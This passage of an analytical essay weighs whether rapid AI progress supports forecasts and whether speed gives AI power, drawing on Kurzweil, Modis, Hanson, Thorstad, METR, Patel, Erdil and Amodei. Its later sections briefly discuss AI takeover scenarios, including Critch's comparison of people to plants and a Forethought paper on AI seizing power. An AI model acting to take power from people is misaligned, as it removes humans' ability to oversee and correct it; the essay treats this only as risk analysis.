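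The acceleration may still be real. A list of every event above a fixed level of importance would be evidence for it if the events became more frequent towards the present. But nobody can make that list without a scale of importance that covers both the origin of sex and the invention of radio, and no such scale exists.

### Modis's and Turney's warnings

Modis had particular reason to object to Kurzweil's chart because it used his data. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis writes that he had collected 14 lists of milestones, not all of them independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied one without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of 13 of the others, and claimed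 15 independent sources.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he grouped 302 entries from the lists into 28 milestones and averaged the dates in each cluster. The averages put the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs about 55 million years ago, which is 11 million years too late, but an error of that size hardly shows on a logarithmic chart. He also considers that there may have been no acceleration at all, and that it may only appear so because people remember recent events better. Someone told him to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was.

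Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, gave similar warnings, although he believed that evolution is speeding up. He simulated a population of 2,000 digital genomes that had to match a target, which changed after every 8,000 births. Half of each genome only determined whether parts of the other half could mutate. The share of those parts that could mutate rose from about 50% to 95% over 5 million births, and the population came to improve more between target changes. Evolution can therefore speed itself up. But the share was still about 95% after 10 million births, so the acceleration in this simulation did not last. Turney thought it could continue if genomes were allowed to grow.

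Turney saw three problems with counting innovations to test for acceleration in the real world. Records of the recent past are better, growing populations contain more innovators, and somebody has to decide which innovations are important enough to count.

Unlike the other two problems, population growth can cause a real acceleration. About 4 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, and the population has since grown about 2,000-fold. If people were as inventive now as they were then, inventions would come about 2,000 times as often. But this would give no reason to expect further acceleration once the population stopped growing, unless machines did the inventing.

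Turney proposed tests that do not require counting innovations. If evolution is speeding up, life should spread into barren places faster and recover from mass extinctions sooner, and new species should replace old ones more quickly. The last prediction looks doubtful, because the background extinction rate of marine animals has fallen since the Cambrian.

### Do independent lists help?

Defenders of the single curve reply that people working separately have found the same pattern. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a turning point around the middle of this century. Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the curve, disputes this, saying that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, calculated no date for a singularity, that Kurzweil never derived one mathematically, and that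 Panov's calculation gave 2004.

Korotayev's comparison of Panov and Modis is more persuasive because his equations for their two lists are nearly identical, even though neither knew of the other's work. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists and Modis entirely on English-language works, with no sources in common. They also often chose different events, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

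The similarity between two independently compiled lists of events rules out the possibility that one person's eccentric choices produced the curve, but not that both compilers shared a bias. Two people would get similar curves from different events if the acceleration were real, but also if they both knew more about recent history than about the distant past. Almost everyone has that bias, so comparing independent lists cannot show which explanation is right.

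### Hanson's growth modes

Measuring acceleration by economic output avoids having to choose milestones. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last, fit estimates of world output over two million years better than a hyperbola does.

In his model, a new way of living starts small within the old economy, grows at its own faster rate and eventually becomes larger. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

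(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Hanson's model uses a parameter, a, to describe how one growth mode gives way to the next. When a is 1, the two modes add up, and a higher value makes the change more abrupt. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other grow. He put the growth of animal brains before these three economic modes for comparison.

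| Mode | What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | 150 |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | 250 |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years (15 years around 2000) | 140 (60) |

Industry has two doubling times because Hanson thought the change from farming was still under way. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he expected the doubling time to fall from 15 years towards six.

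Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model also has more adjustable parameters, which helps any model fit. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that Hanson, like most researchers on the subject, did not measure the quality of fit systematically.

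Hanson's method avoids the milestone problem for the past several thousand years because it measures growth in world output, which doesn't depend on which events one chooses. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years in the late 20th century, so growth really did accelerate, by about 60-fold.

The evidence for earlier periods is much weaker. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so researchers infer it from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence. Hanson used only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

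Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not a form of output either. He combined estimates that the largest animals doubled in mass every 70 million years and that brains doubled relative to body size every 50 million. Joining the result to a series on economic output does not make evolution and economics one process. Hanson's model does not support a smoothly accelerating curve even for human history, because growth within each mode is steady. *A note on historical economic growth* treats continuous acceleration and separate modes as competing explanations of the same record.

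Hanson nevertheless used the model to forecast that if the next mode were faster by a similar factor, the world economy would double about every two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave a range of a week to a month and suggested that the change might come by about 2075, probably through machines able to replace human labour. Speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months, so his range requires the doubling time to fall to about six years first.

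### Growth since these models were published

The doubling time of world output has not fallen. Output has grown about 3.5% a year since 2000, doubling every 20 years. This counts against Hanson's expectation that industrial growth would keep speeding up, though his next growth mode could still arrive. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900.

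Kurzweil's forecast of a century of progress by about 2026 is hard to check because he gives no unit for progress. If the unit is economic output, he was far off. A century of growth at 3.5% a year multiplies output by 31, but output has grown only about 2.4-fold since 2000. Computing is the best case for his law. In 2001 he put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at one year and expected it to keep shrinking, but Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips, given earlier, are 1.7 to 2.5 years.

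Modis tested two curves against his milestones. If change had kept growing exponentially, new milestones would have arrived in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then every six days by 2022. That did not happen. He preferred an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. On that curve, change was fastest in the mid-1990s and the next milestone would come in 2033.

Modis was right that growth eventually slows, but he has judged the timing poorly. In 2012 he expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, but well over half were online by then. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold. It rose about thirtyfold, from 3.1 billion on Intel's Poulson chip in 2012 to 92 billion on Apple's M3 Max in 2023. Language models are a strong candidate for the next milestone,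 and they became widely used about a decade before 2033.

Slow economic growth does not prove that the long acceleration is over. Coefficient Giving points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and the recent wave of AI proofs in mathematics may be part of another. But such a burst would support Hanson's separate growth modes at least as well as a single curve, and it would not show that the same process has operated since the first cells.

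## Whether a fast rate supports a forecast

Harari, Kurzweil and Hanson all used a rate of change to predict when something would happen. Forecasts like theirs depend on one or more of these inferences:

1. AI develops so many times faster than evolution did, so it will reach a certain stage by a certain date.
2. AI has followed a measured trend, so the trend will continue.
3. The trend will reach a certain value, so AI will then be able to do a certain kind of work.

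Premise 4 of the digital time argument is that the fast rate will last. Even if this is true, it is not enough to derive a date from a comparison with evolution or to show what machines will be able to do on that date.

### From a ratio to a date

Evolution took about 1.4 billion years to get from amoebas to *T. rex*. If AI develops 10 million times as fast, the same step takes 140 years, so AI's equivalent of *T. rex* would arrive in about 2163, counting from Harari's 2023 talk. At 100 million times as fast, the step takes 14 years and the date is about 2037. Both ratios are easy to obtain. Moravec's count of bits and neurons gives about 10 million, and combining growth in training compute with better algorithms gives over 100 million.

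The calculation also needs a starting point. Harari called the AI of 2023 an amoeba, while Moravec compared his laboratory's robots of 2000 to guppies. By Moravec's count, large computers had as many bits in about 1995 as the big dinosaurs had neurons. By that measure, an AI *T. rex* existed nearly 30 years before Harari predicted one. The endpoint is also unclear because Harari does not say what an AI *T. rex* could do.

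Even if the start and end points of the comparison are fixed, a speed ratio gives a date only if AI progress follows the same path as biological evolution. The largest brains barely grew during 150 million years of dinosaurs. At ten million times the speed, the equivalent stall in AI would last 15 years, but nobody has a reason to expect AI to stall at that point or for that long.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

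Extrapolating from measurements of AI itself has worked much better lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer, but their forecasts were still too low.

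| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
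| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he underestimated how quickly a low score can rise on a steady trend. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases.

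His FrontierMath forecasts, 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, imply that the odds of solving a problem would double every six to eight months. The odds actually doubled about every two months between the end of 2025, when the best score was 40%, and September 2026.

None of the forecasts that Todd scored needed a comparison with evolution. For his own, he started from four sources of progress, including larger training runs and longer reasoning before an answer, and asked whether each would keep working. A forecaster who had extended the faster trend would have been more accurate than almost everyone else.

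That advice is easier to give now than it was in early 2025, when forecasters had two trends to choose from. If progress had returned to the older, slower trend, the people who picked the faster one would now look wrong. Some forecasts were also too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too optimistic, and things that AI company leaders expected within six months took 6 to 18 months. AI did not slow down over these eighteen months, but that is a short test, and it gives much less reason for confidence about 2040.

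### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence can keep growing very fast. He argues against the idea that self-improving AI will become smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Premise 4 is weaker because it does not require acceleration. If intelligence could be measured in units and doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad criticises, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

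Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible is not enough. This was a fair complaint in 2022. Since then, METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, which is some of the evidence Thorstad wanted. But the finding is still open to an objection he raises in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, that fast growth at one point on a curve does not show that growth will stay fast further along.

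Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold.

Chips still improved throughout those 43 years because companies kept adding people and money. This effort rose 18-fold, which is about one doubling per decade. As ideas get harder to find, progress therefore slows only if effort fails to keep up, and AI systems that do research could increase effort far faster than hiring did.

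Bostrom puts the relationship between effort and difficulty into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose the AI does the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and assumed that a constant effort had produced it, but the effort had risen 18-fold.

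This is Thorstad's best argument, because it removes the main historical support for the infinite curve. It leaves open whether recalcitrance in AI research now rises slowly enough for AI's own contribution to outweigh it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. At its current strength, in the simplest version of this loop, each improvement would lead to another 10% to 20% as large, and the whole series would add 11% to 25% to the original gain. Naam published this in September 2026, before METR's report, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

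### Slow steps in AI research

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the computing that experiments require. Better researchers can think of more experiments, but each experiment still needs chips to run on.

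METR (2026) guessed in July that research and development at Anthropic would go twice as fast overall once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. At least two simple formulas fit that guess. In one, 30% of the work cannot speed up at all, and researchers who are u times as productive make the whole

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/u)

times as fast. In the other, researchers can partly make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully, and the overall speed-up is u^0.553.

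| Researchers' productivity | Speed-up with a fixed slow step | Speed-up if skill can replace computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 45.7 |

The formulas agree at today's speeds but differ enormously later, so the present speed-up is poor evidence of how far the process can go. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, both formulas also give a figure higher than the 1.9 METR measured, though staff may well be overestimating. The volume of code, another common measure, could mislead too. According to the July note, AI may use twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and some of the code may be for low-value projects that nobody would have attempted without it.

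According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

### Chips, power and money

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. He noted that the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if they draw too much power, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He reported that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s if it had not ended already. AI has grown despite these limits because companies bought many more chips as well as better ones.

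Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Epoch AI reports that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the supply would have grown only about sixtyfold by the middle of 2026, so either sales rose much faster at first or the 1,000-fold figure is too high.

The essay's explanation is more useful than its number. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already took place on computers. AI companies could use all of this immediately, but they can't repeat that gain. Future growth will depend more on new factories and power plants, which take years to build.

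A slower supply of computing could delay new abilities considerably. In a 2025 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for long timelines on the grounds that AI had gained a major new ability, such as game playing or fluent language, about once for every thousandfold increase in computing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes just over four years. If spending stops growing and compute increases only because a dollar buys twice as much every 1.7 years, it takes 17 years. The rule rests on only a few examples. It also ignores better algorithms, so 17 years is probably too long, but the forecast still depends heavily on whether spending keeps growing.

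### From a trend to an ability

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. He invites anyone who disagrees to propose measures that improve exponentially.

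METR has since supplied such a measure, its time horizon, though Lewis's objection that no measure of AI has equal units applies to it too. Linear gains can also be enough for AI to overtake humans. Chess programs gained a steady 46 rating points a year and overtook the world champion.

A more practical difficulty is knowing what a score implies about an AI's ability to do other work. In *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel talks with Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown. Patel recalls asking him in an earlier interview whether an AI good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought the medal would be one more benchmark, and Patel now calls that answer wise and correct.

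Todd made the opposite mistake. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, and AI solved one in September 2026. High scores on mathematics tests were a good guide to how well AI would do mathematical research, though a poor one for most other jobs.

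The economic forecasts that Todd reviewed support the same conclusion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now, even though they had badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

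### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

In June 2025 Patel published an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site explaining why he did not think human-level AI was "right around the corner". His main reason was that models could not keep learning on the job. By 13 November 2026 he had changed his mind. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports him saying that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes him as expecting AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

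Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks that current models are narrow. He remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI research is itself one of the narrow areas where AI can become very good. Researchers can check their progress quickly, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Discoveries in AI also tend to spread to other uses. Engineers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at producing text and images of all kinds.

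One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining the right measures and collecting the data for them is most of the work. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and text written by models. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects that AI will be able to do it too. This is a good reply about training on text, but it does not cover skills that nobody can yet test quickly.

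Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as they made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so he is predicting a sixfold speed-up, roughly three times what METR measured at Anthropic.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks a speed-up of that kind is possible but unlikely to come soon. He discusses it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He says they differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better methods on a fixed amount of computing power and each gain makes the next one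 come sooner.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that once AI can do all of AI research, such a loop is plausible even if hardware stops improving. If Forethought is right, extending past trends will give dates that are too late, because the rate of progress will rise. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose current AI is still some distance from full automation, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's rate before October 2025.

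| Progress still needed | Time if the rate stays at 1.9 times the old one | Time if the rate starts at 1.9 and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 13 years | 6.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 26 years | 13.7 years | 3.4 years |

If 26 years of progress are still needed, full automation arrives in 2040 at a constant rate and in 2030 if the rate doubles every year. Those are close to Erdil's and Patel's dates, although neither of them calculated a date this way. Two people could therefore agree on how much progress is still needed and give dates a decade apart. The amount needed also matters less if progress accelerates. Halving it from 26 years to 13 brings the date forward by nearly seven years at a constant rate, but by less than one year if the rate keeps doubling.

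METR's figure does not support either column over the other, because it compares average rates in two periods. Forecasters have also been poor at predicting acceleration. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Observations that would separate the views

If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2029, that will be only weak evidence for Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's. Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it somewhat under 50%, so someone who began with equal confidence in both should then favour Erdil by a little more than 60 to 40.

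Measuring how fast AI methods improve when computing does not grow would be more informative and could be done sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a suitable quantity, effective compute, as the factor by which developers would have had to increase an older model's computing to match a newer one, using the methods of the older model's time and about three months to adapt them. If effective compute rises fiftyfold in a year and actual computing rises fivefold, better methods account for the remaining factor of ten.

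If this factor rose from ten a year to a hundred while the company had no more computing for experiments, that would be strong evidence for a software-only singularity. If it stayed near ten even as AI took over most of the researchers' work, computing would be the bottleneck, and Erdil's later date would look more plausible. However, the company would have to share its figures, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

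Full automation of research would not by itself guarantee faster progress. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a model to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably beginning with a small model. That may well happen, but the model might do the work no faster than people do.

Patel's view also requires progress in AI research to produce more general abilities, and he and Erdil suggest similar tests of this. Patel proposes measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which people do much faster than current models. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI did most AI research by then but still learned new games slowly, Patel's route from narrow progress to general ability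 would look doubtful.

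## Whether speed gives power

The fifth premise of the digital time argument is that whatever changes faster gains power over what changes slowly. Power here means being able to get one's way when others object. The premise needs separate support, because AI could match the best human researchers by 2030, as Patel expects, without people losing control of anything. Speed alone is a poor guide to power. Bacteria evolve far faster than people, and some strains have become resistant to the drugs doctors use against them, but bacteria have not gained this kind of power over people.

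### People as plants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues for the premise by comparing people to plants. When someone asks how AI could harm humanity, he shows them a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who hardly seem to move. He then asks them to imagine a year in which machines all over the world act 10 million times faster than people. For the machines, that year would last 10 million years, and people would seem almost as still as plants. Since people rarely show much regard for plants in their way, Critch thinks fast machines might show little regard for people.

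The comparison with plants fits the figure of 10 million well. A person walks at about 1.4 metres a second, 12 million times as fast as a plant that grows a centimetre a day. But the figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, and clock rate is a bad guide to how fast a machine thinks. The film better shows how existing machines compare with people in speed. The artist apparently shot it at 1,300 frames a second for playback at 50, which slows people down 26-fold. Leading language models write 20 to 30 times as fast as people speak.

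Speed probably doesn't explain people's power over plants either. Cattle move and react at roughly human speed, yet people decide where cattle live, whether they breed and when they die. Houseflies react several times faster than people and have no power over them. People dominate plants, cattle and flies because people can make tools and carry out long plans together. Machines that could do the same would be dangerous at any speed, though more so if they were fast.

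A fast mind could turn its speed into influence by dealing with many people at once. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, it could hold a thousand phone conversations and give each one its full attention. It would still have to wait for people to answer and then to do what it asked.

Moving objects quickly is harder than thinking quickly. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster carries 10,000 times the energy. Critch imagines machines taking people apart for their carbon atoms, but the machines would first have to build the equipment, and managers that think 10 million times faster do not speed up a factory by the same factor.

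### Too little time to adapt

Harari's argument works with much smaller differences in speed. He thinks people can adapt to a great deal if they have time, but that AI will advance too quickly for them to do so. In *Nexus*, he compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. People learned how to live in industrial societies partly through terrible experiments, including imperialism and totalitarianism, and he fears that similar mistakes with AI would do even more harm.

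*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought, illustrates a shortage of time by imagining all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

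The danger in the scenario comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If everything sped up tenfold, people included, the same events would happen sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The paper argues that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade, mainly because research effort could grow so fast. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as a year earlier, so AI's research effort could grow 25-fold a year. The paper describes this as more than 500 times faster, based on yearly percentage growth. Measured by doubling time, it is about 80 times as fast,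 since human effort doubles every 18 years and AI effort would double every 2.6 months.

Even at 80 times, AI would soon do nearly all the thinking in research. If people and AI did equal amounts at the start of a year, AI would be doing 24 times as much by the end. How much progress follows depends on what else research needs. According to the paper, mathematics and computer science will probably speed up more than drug development and particle physics, which rely on slow or expensive experiments.

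The missile crisis example strongly supports the claim that hurried people would decide badly, but it is weaker evidence that speed gives power, because Khrushchev would have had to hurry too. When both sides are short of time, accidents become more likely, but neither side gains an advantage. Speed shifts power when only one side has it. The paper lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control AI as separate dangers, and in either case the fast party could act before anyone else had time to respond. For this reason, the paper recommends that governments agree on how to share power before the acceleration starts.

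### Brand's pace layers

In an essay published by the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded, Stewart Brand holds nearly the opposite of the fifth premise. He divides a civilisation into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try new things, while the slow ones preserve what works and limit what the fast ones can do. "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power," he writes. His model is a conifer forest, where a needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years and the forest over a thousand. The crown limits what the needle can do, and the forest limits the crown.

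Brand already mentioned the singularity in the essay, which comes from his 1999 book. He thought people need not fear that such a runaway process would crash the whole system, because the slower layers can usually isolate and absorb the disruption.

In stock markets, an algorithm's speed can make its owner rich, but it gives the algorithm no say in the rules. Trading firms value speed so much that one cable runs straight through the Allegheny Mountains to save 1.3 milliseconds between Chicago and New York, as the media scholar Jakko Kemper (2024) recounts in *Deep Time and Microtime*. Yet for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading on US exchanges for 15 minutes, even for the fastest algorithms. Regulators and exchanges took months to agree on that rule.

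Brand's own examples show that slow layers don't have all the power. He warns that commerce will destroy forests and fisheries if governance and culture let it force its pace on nature, and he blames the disasters of the French and Russian revolutions on sudden changes in governance.

A system can also absorb a shock that destroys some of its members. Chestnut blight, a fungal disease, reached New York in about 1904 and killed some 4 billion American chestnut trees within 50 years. The forests survived, with oaks and other trees replacing the chestnuts. Civilisation might likewise absorb AI while people end up with far less power than they have now.

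The theory of pace layers is hard to test, and Brand has never claimed otherwise. The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking* quotes him calling his diagram "a data free document". The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling uses the layers to explain why designers cannot remake the world overnight, but says that the idea is neither scientific nor falsifiable. The theory is a useful reminder that slow things can limit fast ones, but it can't show which will prevail in a particular case.

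### What a fast mind has to wait for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more specific about what would hold back a fast mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
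- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can be slow to change even when a technology works well.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy.

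Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that many of these discoveries are delayed by the lack of a good idea rather than the lack of an experiment. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

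He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The second scenario is at least as fast on average, so his doubt is about a fixed delay. Researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment a certain number of times, however clever they are. If that takes two years, it rules out 100 years of progress in one year but hardly slows 1,000 years of progress in ten.

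Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but argues that human failings, laws and institutions will slow progress more than he expects. His own example of Covid vaccines supports this. Regulators approved the new mRNA vaccines in nine months, which was very fast, but he thinks two months might have been enough, which would make the other seven avoidable delay, even in an emergency. Amodei expects such limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. That is plausible for experiments, but changing a law usually requires the consent of people who may have good reasons to refuse.

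### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows how much a slow step matters. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some steps have to happen one after another. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for analysis and 20 for laboratory tests. If machines do the analysis a thousand times faster, it takes less than two hours, but the tests still take 20 days, so the project is about five times as fast. Making the analysis a million times faster would save less than two more hours, while halving the test time would save ten days.

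| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | 1 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |

A slow step that makes up 1% of the original work reduces a millionfold speed-up to a hundredfold one, as the last two rows show. Very high operating speeds are therefore useful only for tasks with almost no slow steps.

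Amdahl's law also suggests that when thinking becomes fast and cheap, power goes to whoever owns the slow step that remains. In the example, the laboratory's share of the project's time rises from a fifth to more than 99%, so its owner can charge a great deal. The makers of the fast memory in AI chips were in a similar position in late 2025, when memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production. This is the best version of Brand's slogan because it explains why a slow thing can have power over fast ones and predicts which slow thing will have it.

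The law limits how fast a project can go, but winning a contest only requires being faster than the opponent. A company that finishes in 20 days will beat a rival that takes 100, even if both have to wait for the same kind of laboratory. An army or a government that did everything five times as fast as its opponents would also have an enormous advantage. Slow steps make it very unlikely that machines could remake the world in an afternoon, but people with fast machines could still get far ahead of people without them.

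### Invention and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people are the main source of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each happens at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

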